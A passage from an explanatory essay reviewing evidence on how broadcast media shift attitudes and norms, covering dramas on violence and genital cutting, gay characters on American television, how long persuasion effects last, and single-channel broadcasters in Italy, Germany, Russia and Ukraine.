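Eight months later the films had not changed people's views on whether a husband may hit his wife. But among women who had attended, average willingness to report a beating to parents, village leaders or the police was 13 points higher than the 36 percent in the other villages. The share who expected the community to scold them for gossiping was 11 points lower than the 63 percent in the other villages. In the terms used for Paluck's trial in Rwanda, the women's personal beliefs stayed the same, but they thought the community would be more likely to approve of speaking up (a prescriptive norm).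 *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke, 2020) later found signs that the films worked by making accusations more credible.

Violence also seems to have fallen, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on willingness to report. In the comparison villages, 21 percent of women reported that a woman in their household had experienced violence in the past six months, and the share was 5 percentage points lower in the villages that saw the films. The researchers had not listed this measure in their plan, and the fall in the number of incidents, which they had listed, was not statistically significant. Reports from village health workers, and from villagers about their community, showed no fall. Green and colleagues say that the result could be a fluke and needs replication.

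The charity NOVAH is running a larger test in Rwanda of whether drama can reduce partner violence. It has produced two seasons of a radio serial on the subject and is evaluating the second with 2,400 couples.

### A soap opera in Egypt

The Egyptian government banned female genital cutting in 2008, but a 2016 estimate put its prevalence at 87.5 percent. Some village clerics still defend the practice, and doctors now perform most of the procedures. *Berry Leaves*, a state-backed soap opera made with the United Nations Population Fund, dealt with cutting, child marriage and family planning.

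Mousa, Mohamed and Green (2026), in *Drama and Doctrine*, condensed it into 90-minute dramas. They randomly assigned people in the southern governorate of Luxor to watch a drama about cutting and early marriage, one about family planning, or one that had the same characters but covered neither subject. The drama about cutting raised opposition to the practice by 0.19 standard deviations, the same size as cable's estimated effect on women's autonomy in India. Viewers also became less likely to believe that cutting was good for fertility or that Islam required it. The family planning drama had weak and inconsistent effects.

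Mousa and her colleagues repeated the experiment in a second governorate, Sohag, where people were more opposed to family planning, and found the same pattern seven months after the viewing. They measured what people thought and said, which may not predict whether parents will have a daughter cut. But in interviews six months after the Luxor screenings, people who had watched the drama about cutting were 17 percentage points more likely to bring up the practice unprompted as a pressing problem. The interviewers did not know which drama each person had seen.

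### Producers' figures and randomised trials

Producers have usually reported much larger effects than these. Population Media Center compared married women in Ethiopia's Amhara region who did and did not listen to its serial *Yeken Kignit*. The share who had ever used contraception rose by 55 points among listeners and 24 points among non-listeners, a gap of 31 points. Women who were already interested in family planning were probably more likely to listen, which would widen the gap. *Educating Through Television* (Singhal and Rogers, 1989) describes a survey that producers in Nigeria relied on after adding family planning to a variety show. Nearly everyone surveyed had seen the series, and 74 percent could recall the lead character's phrases. These results measure attention and memory, and are weak evidence of any effect on behaviour.

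| Programme | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Acompáñame*, Mexico | Before and after | 33% more clinic enrolments |
| *Yeken Kignit*, Ethiopia | Listeners and non-listeners | 31 points more growth in ever using contraception |
| *MTV Shuga*, Nigeria | Random assignment | 3.1 points more HIV testing |
| Radio campaign, Burkina Faso | Random assignment | 5.1 points more contraceptive use |
| Short films, Uganda | Random assignment | 5 points fewer households with violence |

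The estimates differ partly because they use different units. The 33 percent rise in Mexico sounds far larger than the 5.1-point effect in Burkina Faso, but clinics there also gave about 37 percent more family planning consultations where the campaign ran. The Mexican figure is therefore believable for a successful campaign, though it doesn't show that *Acompáñame* caused the rise. The Ethiopian gap is about six times the Burkinabe effect. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the Burkinabe figure includes women who never heard the campaign, but much of it probably arises because people who chose to listen already differed from those who didn't.

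The trials are not entirely independent of the programmes either. Murray works for Development Media International, and Green, Wilke and Cooper commissioned the films they tested. Their results are more trustworthy because they used random assignment and, in most cases, named their outcomes in advance. Such trials can also produce results that are unwelcome to producers. An earlier trial of a Development Media International campaign on child survival in Burkina Faso found no effect on child deaths, its main outcome.

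*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio drama, mostly from 2009 to 2020. On average, drama moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21. Effects tended to be larger in laboratories and online than in the field, so these averages probably overstate what a broadcaster could achieve. The estimate for perceived norms was positive but not statistically significant, largely because few experiments had measured norms. Dramas written to persuade were no more effective than ordinary entertainment. Brazil's telenovelas, which were not a family planning campaign, seem to have lowered births, though some of their writers did use them to promote liberal values.

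### What the successful programmes had in common

Telling a story helps less than the method's advocates suppose. In the 14 comparisons Rahmani and colleagues found between a drama and a factual message with the same content, the drama did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), a review of 30 earlier reviews, found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade better than statistics. The main benefit of a story may be that people choose to watch it, which an experiment that recruits its audience can't measure.

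There is little evidence that long programmes work better than short ones. Viewers saw about 20 minutes of film in Uganda, 90 minutes in Egypt and three hours in Nigeria, while the Burkinabe campaign ran for two and a half years. None of these trials compared programmes of different lengths, and they measured different outcomes, so longer exposure may still have a benefit.

All of them had local settings. In a separate Ugandan survey, 84 percent of people who watched the films said the events could have happened in their own village. But *Hum Log* was also thoroughly local, and so was the Egyptian family planning drama. That drama came from the same serial as the successful Egyptian one and had the same characters and length, so the subject must account for the difference. In Nigeria, too, one series increased HIV testing but not condom use.

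The programmes seem to have worked best where people already had some reason to act but one thing stopped them. Many Burkinabe women wanted to avoid pregnancy but feared that contraception would make them sterile. More than 70 percent of Ugandan women already thought that intervening would prevent further violence, but they feared their neighbours' reaction. This resembles what Lazarsfeld and Merton called canalization, which means directing an attitude that people already have. This pattern would also explain why Ugandan viewers' views on wife-beating and Burkinabe women's ideal number of children did not change. The Egyptian drama is a partial exception, since it increased opposition to a practice that most families followed. But it also worked largely by correcting mistaken beliefs.

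Viewers also needed services they could use. The researchers in Burkina Faso chose villages within five kilometres of a health centre, and fewer than 3 percent of clinics had run out of any given contraceptive. The Nigerian participants had a voucher for a free test. When Mexican television showed *Vencer el Miedo* ("Overcome the Fear") in 2020, its producers set up a telephone line with professional counsellors. *From Watching to Calling* compared 11,878 calls with the plot and found that the transitional characters, and how closely they resembled viewers, were central to who called and when. Access is not always enough, however, as the availability of condoms in Nigeria shows.

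A programme must also reach the people whose behaviour is the problem. *I have learned that nothing is given for free* (Howard-Merrill, Pichon et al., 2024) is a study of a Tanzanian radio drama about older men who give girls money or gifts in exchange for sex. Girls followed the drama closely and described changes in their own thinking. Few men took part, and the researchers found no clear change in them.

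## Gay characters on television and attitudes to gay people

Gay characters were almost absent from American television before the early 1990s and became common over the next decade. During the same years Americans began to accept same-sex relationships, and support for same-sex marriage later rose faster than any other opinion measured in the country's long-running surveys. WGBH's *How TV Brought Gay People Into Our Homes* (2012) presents the psychological evidence alongside then Vice President Joe Biden's recent remark that *Will & Grace*, a comedy about a gay lawyer who lives with a straight woman, had helped change the public's mind.

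### From meeting people to watching them

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that people become less prejudiced against a group when they meet its members as equals, share common goals with them and get to know them properly, and when nobody in authority opposes the contact. This is called the contact hypothesis. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduced prejudice.

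Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2005) proposed in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* that characters on a screen can have a similar effect. Viewers form impressions of a character much as they do of a neighbour, although the acquaintance is one-sided. Someone who has never knowingly met a gay man might learn from television that gay men differ from one another and from the stereotype. Schiappa and his colleagues thought equal status and common goals mattered little for a television audience, but they still required more than a superficial acquaintance. They expected prejudice to fall when viewers repeatedly saw varied and likeable gay characters, and to fall most among those who knew few gay people.

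### Three programmes

They tested the idea on students in the American Midwest, with these results:

| Programme | Students | Who did not watch, or had not yet watched | Improvement in attitudes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Six Feet Under*, a drama | 174 | The same class, five weeks earlier | 0.35 |
| *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a makeover show | 160 | A randomly chosen half | 0.4 to 0.5 |
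| *Dress to Kill*, a comedy routine | 61 | A randomly chosen half | 0.4 |

The *Six Feet Under* students had signed up for a university course about the series, in which two of the main characters are a gay couple. They watched ten episodes and did not discuss them in class until the study was over. The researchers randomly chose which students would answer the attitude questions at the start as well as the end, but all the students watched the series, so anything else that happened in those five weeks could have changed their views. The researchers treated the starting average, which came from only 56 students, as if it had no margin of error. A test that allows for the error gives a result about half as strong, though still statistically significant. Attitudes to lesbians hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the students were simply becoming more liberal about everything.

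In each episode of *Queer Eye*, five gay men redo a straight man's home, clothes and cooking. In the experiment, half of the students, chosen at random, watched three episodes before answering the questions, and the others answered first. Again only attitudes to gay men improved, so a good mood from watching television is unlikely to explain the change. But the students who watched first answered immediately afterwards, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

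The comedian Eddie Izzard performed *Dress to Kill* in women's clothing. Students who saw it became more accepting of men who dress as women, while students who heard a lecture on public speaking did not. Some of the change probably came from new information, since Izzard explains in the routine that such men are usually heterosexual.

If the theory is right, viewers become less prejudiced because they come to like the characters. Students who watched *Queer Eye* and liked the five men more also changed more, with correlations of about 0.3. Liking Izzard was closely related to students' attitudes at the end but not to how much those attitudes had changed, as would be expected if students who were already accepting found Izzard more appealing.

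### The Will & Grace survey

Schiappa and his colleagues surveyed 245 university students about *Will & Grace* and published the results in 2006. Students who watched more often, or felt more involved with the characters, were less prejudiced against gay men. The link with involvement was strongest among students who had few or no gay acquaintances and was not significant among those with three or more gay friends. The researchers inferred that television could substitute for contact with gay people when viewers had little of it.

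Students in this survey were not randomly assigned to watch the show, and those who disliked gay men had an obvious reason to avoid it. The difference between students with and without gay friends does not settle whether watching changed attitudes. Students with several gay friends were probably nearly all tolerant already, so their attitudes could vary little with viewing, whatever the cause. The other studies gave mixed support. Among the *Queer Eye* students, those without close gay friends improved by 6.6 points on a 60-point range and the others by 4.1, a difference of borderline significance. In the *Six Feet Under* class, only three of ten comparisons went in the expected direction, and none of those three was significant.

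Mustafaj and Dal Cin studied how stereotypes affect what people watch, though the stereotypes were about who can be a genius. People with strong stereotypes tended not to choose programmes whose characters contradicted those stereotypes, according to the University of Michigan's Research Center for Group Dynamics. In a second study, described by Forrest (2024), such viewers also tended to dismiss those characters as unrealistic. An experiment that assigns everyone to watch *Queer Eye* therefore includes people who would not have chosen to watch it at home.

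### Larger reviews and a newer experiment

*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas, Bessarabova and Massey, 2020) combined 79 results from 21,857 people, covering many kinds of group. Positive portrayals of a group were associated with less prejudice (r = −0.23). In an audience where half had seen such a portrayal and half were prejudiced, a correlation of that size would mean that about 38 percent of those who saw it were prejudiced, compared with 62 percent of the rest. Negative portrayals were associated with more prejudice (r = 0.31). Television can therefore worsen attitudes to a group at least as easily as it improves them.

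Banas and his co-authors also found stronger effects in experiments than in surveys. If the link arose only because tolerant people choose tolerant shows, it should have been stronger in the surveys. But the effects in experiments may be larger because researchers usually make sure that participants pay attention, and question them soon afterwards.

The average for screen contact is about as large as the correlation of −0.21 that Schiappa and his colleagues cite for contact in general. It would be surprising if watching a gay man on television did as much as knowing one. The similarity may be partly due to publication bias, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2024) describes an earlier review of 27 contact experiments that measured outcomes after a delay. The average reduction in prejudice was 0.39 standard deviations,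 but more precise studies found smaller effects, and in the three most rigorous the reduction was 0.016. Pettigrew and Tropp had concluded that publication bias did not explain their results. Small experiments with television clips are at least as prone to publication bias as contact experiments.

A newer trial gave weaker results than the original *Queer Eye* study. In *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style*, Yao, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2023) had 241 people watch either the *Queer Eye* remake or a show with the Japanese tidying expert Marie Kondo. *Queer Eye* was linked to better attitudes to gay men only through how much viewers liked the cast. Viewers who felt they could predict Kondo's behaviour reported both more positive and more negative attitudes to Asian women, so getting to know a character evidently does not always lead to approval.

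### Television sets and tolerance in 70 countries

In *Getting the Message Out* (2015), Ayoub and Garretson looked for a media effect in surveys from more than 70 countries, which asked people to rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They expected young people to be more tolerant than old people mainly where media were plentiful and the press was free, because the young were still forming their opinions when gay characters began to appear.

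The age gap did vary in this way. People born in 1980 averaged little more than half a point above people born in 1920 in countries with low incomes and few media. The gap was over three points in rich countries with many media. The number of television sets per head predicted the gap better than newspapers, radios or internet access did. Going from the least free press to the freest widened the gap by about two points, twice as much as going from low to high national income.

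These are correlations between countries, and countries with a free press differ from others in their laws, churches and courts. Ayoub and Garretson counted television sets rather than gay characters, and some countries in the data had many sets but few gay characters to watch. At a given level of income, more television sets went with greater tolerance among people born after about 1960 but with less tolerance among older people. Perhaps older viewers disliked what they saw, or perhaps countries with many sets differed in some unrecorded way.

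### American opinion since 1988

The General Social Survey, a national survey begun in 1972, first asked Americans in 1988 whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and about 12 percent agreed. When it next asked, in 2004, 30 percent agreed, and support rose to 46 percent in 2010, 57 percent in 2014 and 67 percent in 2018 (Burge 2019). *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) compared the change up to 2016 with changes in answers to hundreds of other survey questions and found that no measured attitude had moved further or faster.

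The rise has since stopped. Gallup, which words its question differently, recorded 27 percent support in 1996 and a peak of 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (Gallup, 2026) puts support at 65 percent in May 2026. Republican support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent, while Democratic support stayed at 87 percent. The gap between the parties is now 50 points, up from 47 a year earlier, which was then a record (Gallup, 2025).

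People can also support a law without approving of what it allows. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) disputes the usual story that Americans suddenly became comfortable with same-sex relationships, since about half still saw something wrong with such relationships in 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

### What else was changing

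The popular claim about *Will & Grace* doesn't fit the timing of the change in opinion. The General Social Survey has asked about the morality of same-sex relations since 1973, and Rosenfeld found that opinion began to grow more accepting in 1992. The comedian Ellen DeGeneres and the character she played in a sitcom came out in 1997, and *Will & Grace* began in 1998. Like *16 and Pregnant*, these programmes arrived during a change that had already begun, so they may have strengthened it but could not have started it.

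Rosenfeld suggests that Bill Clinton's presidential campaign helped to start the rise in acceptance of gay people. Until 1992 leading politicians had either opposed gay rights or ignored them, and most Americans knew of no gay people whose lives they could compare with what politicians said. Clinton promised support, although as president he signed laws that made gay soldiers hide their sexuality and denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The recent fall in acceptance among Republicans also fits an influence from political leaders, since it came while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes, though part of it may be due to supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party. Voters learn their leaders' positions largely from the media, so on this explanation broadcasting also had an influence, through news more than comedy.

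Many gay people were also coming out. Rosenfeld uses *Newsweek* polls to show a steep rise in the share of Americans who knew that a friend or relative was gay. A 1993 national study by Herek and Glunt found that such contact predicted attitudes to gay men better than age, education, religion or politics. But people are more willing to come out to friends who seem likely to accept them, so part of this link comes from tolerance leading to contact, just as tolerance may lead people to watch *Will & Grace*.

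Only part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from more tolerant younger generations replacing older people who died. Adults under 46 in 2016 had been children, or not yet born, in 1988, and they made up a little under half of all adults. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage and no older person had changed their mind since 1988, support in 2016 would have been about 52 percent. It was actually 59 percent, so many older people must have changed their minds. Rosenfeld's finding that opinion shifted in every birth cohort also implies this.

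Jeremiah Garretson, Ayoub's co-author, makes the best case that television changed attitudes. His dissertation, *Changing Media, Changing Minds*, argues that the parties' split over gay rights in 1992 and the arrival of gay characters on television in the mid-1990s together explain why opinion changed in that decade and not earlier. In a later book, Garretson explains why the root cause is hard to find. Television executives, judges and politicians all watch public opinion, and gay people come out more readily as it improves, but what all these people do also changes opinion.

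Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because American networks showed these programmes to the whole country at once. Some local stations refused to broadcast the episode in which Ellen's character came out, according to The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*. But stations were most likely to refuse where they expected viewers to object, so their areas would be a poor comparison for the rest of the country.

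### From 160 students to a nation

The experiments give fair evidence that a few hours with likeable gay characters can make students report warmer attitudes to gay men straight afterwards, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect explains little of the national trend. According to The State of SIE, a website on entertainment and social change, *Will & Grace* averaged 17.3 million viewers a week in spring 2001, or about 8 percent of American adults. If each viewer's attitudes had permanently shifted by half a standard deviation, as the *Queer Eye* students' did at first, the national average would have moved by 0.04 standard deviations. The rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2016 corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, if attitudes follow a bell curve and people support same-sex marriage once they pass a fixed point on it. The series would therefore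 account for about 3 percent of the change.

The true figure could be much larger, because there were many other programmes and the audience of each changed from year to year. It could also be much smaller, because the students' improvement may have faded within weeks, and the calculation assumes that people who chose to watch had as much room to change as students whom researchers had assigned to watch. Adding up the effects of all the programmes would not give a reliable total either. Banas and his colleagues found that longer exposure did not produce larger effects, so a viewer's fifth gay character may matter much less than the first. Schiappa and his colleagues measured feelings about gay men, and someone can feel warmer towards gay men without wanting to change the marriage laws.

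In an interview published by WGBH, Schiappa told Guy Raz of NPR's *All Things Considered* that the changes in attitudes "are not huge" but can snowball. That would require viewers to influence people who did not watch, which none of his three experiments tested. The questionnaires asked students for their own opinions, not what they thought other people approved of. He and his co-authors suspected, but did not test, that straight characters' friendliness towards gay ones on screen also helped. That friendliness would be a sign to viewers of what others accept.

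## How long media effects last

Schiappa suggested that small changes in viewers' attitudes could snowball, but they would have to last long enough for viewers to pass them on. Some measured media effects vanished within a week, while others were still visible decades later. This is partly because some audiences received only a few messages and others had years of exposure. The audience's age also matters, as do what people did while the influence lasted and whether their neighbours changed too.

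### Campaign advertisements

The clearest evidence of fast decay comes from a campaign for governor of Texas that let researchers randomise its advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, varied how many of the governor's television advertisements ran and when they started. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the governor's standing was 4.7 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, but a week later the effect was about zero (−0.2 points). The main advertisement was mostly an appeal to pride in Texas, so the effect of a message with more substance might have lasted longer.

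Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effects of campaign advertisements fade. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the advertisements that had aired in each person's area. Half of an advertisement's effect was gone after about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the initial effect was about five times as large, but half of it was gone in one or two days and none of it seemed to last.

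The study attributes the different lifespans of advertising effects to how people form opinions. Most people do not weigh a message when they receive it. When asked their opinion, they make one up from whatever comes to mind, and the advertisement soon stops coming to mind. Others judge each message as it arrives and remember the judgement after they have forgotten the message. The study could not observe this directly, but the differences by education fit the explanation. Less educated voters showed larger effects that faded quickly, while voters with a middle level of education showed smaller effects that lasted longer.

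Even a brief influence matters if people make a decision before it fades, and voters can't take back their votes. In the county results for 2000, each viewing of an advertisement the day before the election moved votes about 28 times as much as a viewing in the previous six weeks.

A single message can have a longer-lasting effect than these advertisements did. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading one opinion article moved people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe that effect as fading by about half in ten days and then holding steady. Following an article's argument takes the kind of attention that Hill and colleagues would expect to leave a lasting judgement. Study participants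 probably also read more carefully than they would at home.

### Adding up repeated exposures

Broadcasters repeat themselves, so small effects could build up. Suppose each exposure adds s points of support for a norm, and a fraction d of the accumulated effect remains when the next exposure comes. After the second exposure the total is s + ds, after the third it is s + ds + d²s, and it eventually settles at

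s / (1 − d)

At that level, the amount that fades between exposures is exactly s, which the next exposure restores.

Suppose each exposure adds 3 points and one-third of the effect remains after a month, which is when some chatbot experiments have followed people up. Monthly exposure produces a total effect of 3 points, then 4, then 4.3, and settles at 4.5. If exposure is weekly instead, and the effect decays exponentially, it loses the same fraction each week. With four weeks to the month, the fraction remaining after each week is the fourth root of one-third, or 0.76, and the total settles at about 12.5 points.

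With daily exposure the formula gives 78 points, which is hard to believe. It assumes that every exposure adds as much as the first, but this cannot be exactly right, because a message cannot persuade someone who already agrees. A more realistic version assumes that each exposure persuades 3 percent of the people not yet persuaded. If f is that share, the total settles at f / (1 − d(1 − f)).

| Exposure | Fraction left at the next exposure | Total if each exposure adds 3 points | Total if each persuades 3% of those not yet persuaded |
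|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.33 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Weekly | 0.76 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Daily | 0.96 | 78 | 45 |

The change makes little difference unless exposure is very frequent. But this version still assumes that someone who has ignored nine messages is as likely to accept the tenth as the first.

Hill and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that media effects accumulate. They simulated a presidential race in which voters saw two advertisements a day for one candidate and one for the other, over six weeks. The extra advertisements gained the first candidate 2.9 points on election day, and about half of that gain came from advertisements more than a week old. However, their model assumes, without testing, that the effects remaining from each day add together.

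*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a test in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer, with 83 percent of it remaining after a week, compared with 32 percent after a single message. If the effects had added up, and each had faded at the single message's rate, three messages would have persuaded about 1.4 times as much as one when they came a week apart and 2.2 times as much when they came two days apart. Repetition seems to have renewed the effect without increasing it, and the advantage was gone after eight weeks.

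Few experiments are large enough to settle whether repeated exposure adds to the effect. Baum and colleagues had people read one or two articles from the same partisan news channel, a week apart, and found no reliable gain from the second. But the 95 percent interval for the effect of two Fox News articles ran from about −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of one. Even if a second article worked as well as the first, the simplest adequate test would need more than 12,000 people.

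The total effect of repeated exposure also depends on the shape of the decay. When Hill and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the presidential data, the half-life was 11 days. With a power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens out, it was 2 days, and this curve fitted slightly better. Both curves leave between 5 and 10 percent of the effect after six weeks, but they imply very different totals if exposure continues. By a rough calculation, six weeks of daily exposure would produce 93 percent of the largest possible total on the exponential curve. On the power curve, ten years of daily exposure would produce about six and a half times as much as six weeks, and the total would never level off. A six-week study can't show which curve is right over ten years, and the estimate for the power curve is uncertain enough to allow for a total that does level off.

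### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines a much longer exposure in Italy, to Mediaset, the private television network that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up in the early 1980s. About half of Italians had a good signal by 1985 and almost everyone did by 1990. Until 1991 the network showed mainly light entertainment and films, with no news programmes, and Berlusconi did not enter politics until the end of 1993. The paper uses the terrain design to compare nearby towns with different reception in 1985. By 1990, the towns that Mediaset reached before 1985 had received it for about seven years on average, and the others for about four.

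In their 2018 draft, Durante and colleagues estimate that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect was between 0.7 and 1.0 points in each of the next four elections and disappeared only in 2013, so it lasted about 18 years after the difference in access had ended. The researchers estimate that all the viewing in the 1980s had an effect of 1.5 points, assuming that each extra year of access added the same amount, with no fading between years. They call this "a non-trivial assumption".

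The effect lasted because affected children reached voting age as affected older voters died, not because the same people kept the same opinion. In surveys, early access clearly raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia only among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, by 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points respectively. These age groups watched the most television. Almost none of the children were old enough to vote in 1994, so the older group must have produced most of the early effect.

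Viewers who were already over 55 had grown attached to Mediaset and kept watching its news, which favoured Berlusconi. Their votes may therefore reflect continued exposure, not a lasting effect of the entertainment they saw in the 1980s. A lasting effect is more plausible for people who first watched as children. As adults they did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and were less interested in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to less educated voters. Entertainment may have displaced childhood reading and study that was hard to make up later.

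In 2013, the Five Star Movement, a new party with different policies but a similarly simple, populist way of speaking, won a vote share 0.5 percentage points higher in the towns with early access. This suggests that early viewing made people open to a style of politics more than it made them loyal to one man.

### East Germany after reunification

Before 1990, most East Germans could watch West German television, but about a tenth, around Dresden and in the north-east, could not. By the end of 1990 everyone had the same channels, so any later difference between the two groups must come from earlier viewing or from some other difference between those areas and the rest of East Germany.

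Some differences faded within a few years. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, by Bursztyn and Cantoni, compared what households bought in 1993 and 1998. In 1993, households in areas that had received Western television spent 1.5 percent more on a type of product for each extra minute a day that West German television had advertised it in the 1980s. By 1998 the difference was 0.2 percent and not distinguishable from zero. Total spending did not differ in either year. If the decay was exponential, the half-life was roughly 20 months, far longer than for a campaign advertisement. But the difference may have shrunk without people forgetting the advertisements, because households around Dresden, which had not received Western television, were seeing the same advertisements by then and may have caught up.

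Decisions about children and marriage are harder to undo than weekly purchases. Bönisch and Hyll (2022), in *Television and fertility*, found that access to Western television lowered births in East Germany. The East German state promoted larger families, and families in its television series of the 1980s had about four children. On West German television, fewer than 8 percent of female characters had children. Hartmann (2024), in *Television and family demography*, found that Western television made East Germans less likely to marry or have a child and more likely to divorce.

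A lasting difference in family size is not evidence that a programme's influence lasted. A woman who decides against another child near the end of her childbearing years will have a smaller family for life, even if she soon forgets the programme that influenced her. This also applies to the older women in Brazil who had fewer births. A younger woman may only postpone a birth.

Attitudes to foreigners are a better test because they can change back. *Can television reduce xenophobia?* uses surveys from before and after reunification and reports less hostility to foreigners among East Germans who had received Western television. *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) counts newspaper reports of murder and arson against foreigners between 1991 and mid-1993, and finds that access to Western television reduced these crimes by about 1.9 per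 100,000 residents. If the counties were otherwise alike, that implies a rate of roughly 3.4 in counties without access and 1.5 in those with it. The paper also cites research on attacks on refugees in the mid-2010s, about 25 years after the difference in television access ended.

These studies all depend on the same two areas without Western television, Dresden and the Baltic coast, which made up only 25 of the 215 counties. Anything else unusual about those areas could bias every result in the same direction. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different country.

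In 2009 Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that Western television made East Germans more satisfied with the communist regime, perhaps because it made life there easier to bear. In Italy, early access to Mediaset made people about 4 percentage points more likely to agree that immigrants steal jobs, the opposite of the East German findings on foreigners. Years of television can change attitudes lastingly, but the direction of the change depends on the programmes and on what people would otherwise have watched.

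### Norms that sustain themselves

A broadcast's effect can also outlast the broadcast if people come to expect different behaviour from one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described models in which each person acts once enough others do.

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 20 always speak up against a bad leader, 20 never do, and 60 speak up only if at least half the community did so the last time. At first only 20 people speak up, so the 60 stay silent year after year. Then a radio drama persuades 35 of the 60 to speak up for one season. That brings the total to 55, so all 60 speak up the next time, and 80 people keep speaking up even after everyone has forgotten the drama. If the drama had persuaded only 25 of the 60, 45 people would have spoken up, and the number would then have fallen back to 20.

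In the accumulation formula, doubling the effect of each exposure doubles the total effect. In this community, however, a moderate effect produces no lasting change, while a slightly larger one changes the norm permanently. An experiment that persuades scattered individuals could not start such a change, because too few of their neighbours would change with them.

There is little evidence that a broadcast has ever had a permanent effect. Bönisch and Hyll cite work by Li and Zhang, who found that couples were less likely to have a second child when fewer of their neighbours had two. The model requires this kind of influence between people, and it must be strong. Weaker influence would make a broadcast's effect larger and slower to fade, but not permanent.

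Births in Brazil stayed lower for years after Globo's signal arrived, but Globo was still broadcasting. Hill and colleagues point out that a steady flow of messages can maintain an effect that would otherwise fade quickly. To show that a norm could last without the broadcasts, researchers would have to stop them in some places, continue them in others, and see whether behaviour returned to its earlier pattern where they stopped.

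East Germany comes closest to such a test, although the areas without Western television gained it and no area lost it. The difference in attacks on refugees 25 years later could come from a self-sustaining norm, from people keeping the attitudes they had formed by 1990, or from an older difference between the two areas and the rest of the country.

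## Shared audiences and monopoly broadcasters

Several of the largest effects described so far came from broadcasters with few rivals. Globo had a near-monopoly in Brazil while births were falling, and RTLM was more popular than Rwanda's state radio. People might be more influenced by such a broadcaster because they hear no opposing message, spend more time with the broadcaster, or know that their neighbours heard the same thing. Lazarsfeld and Merton's 1948 idea of monopoly covers only the lack of an opposing message.

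### Adding a rival voice

One dissenting channel changed how Russians voted in the parliamentary election of December 1999. The government controlled the other main national channels, which promoted Unity, a party the Kremlin had created a few months earlier. NTV, a private channel that about three-quarters of Russians could receive, favoured the opposition. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared areas with and without NTV. The version published in 2011 found that NTV cut Unity's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

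NTV had taken over transmitters that the Soviet government built for an educational channel, so its reach did not depend on where the opposition was popular. In a survey of individual voters, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier. The result is therefore probably not due only to opposition supporters choosing the channel.

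These effects are far larger than the 0.1 points that Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaigning late in an American general election. Unity was new, so few voters had a settled opinion of it, and without NTV they would have heard mostly one side on television. Enikolopov and colleagues found smaller effects on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. This is consistent with competing messages weakening each other, but these people may also have started with firmer opinions.

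A rival message can also divide an audience. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border that received Russian television with neighbouring ones where the terrain blocked the signal. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections in 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian channels covered both from Moscow's point of view. The broadcasts increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates in places that had previously supported such candidates. People who were already hostile to Russia either did not respond or turned further against it. Survey answers indicated that the broadcasts changed attitudes and did not merely persuade existing supporters to vote.

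The average effect of such a channel depends on who lives within range. Suppose it raises support for its side by 6 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 3 points among opponents. Where 70 percent of people are sympathisers, total support rises by 3.3 points. Where 30 percent are, it falls by 0.3 points, and a study of the average would find almost no effect. In both places the two camps end up 9 points further apart. Peisakhin and Rozenas found a substantial overall gain for pro-Russian candidates because the border region had historically favoured them. The same broadcasts might have reduced those candidates' vote in western Ukraine.

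### One source's share of attention

Audience figures are a poor guide to how much of a person's information comes from one source. The economist Andrea Prat therefore proposed measuring attention share. In the simplest version, a source's share of a follower's attention is 1 divided by the number of news sources that person follows. Its overall attention share is the average across everyone, counting people who don't follow it as zero.

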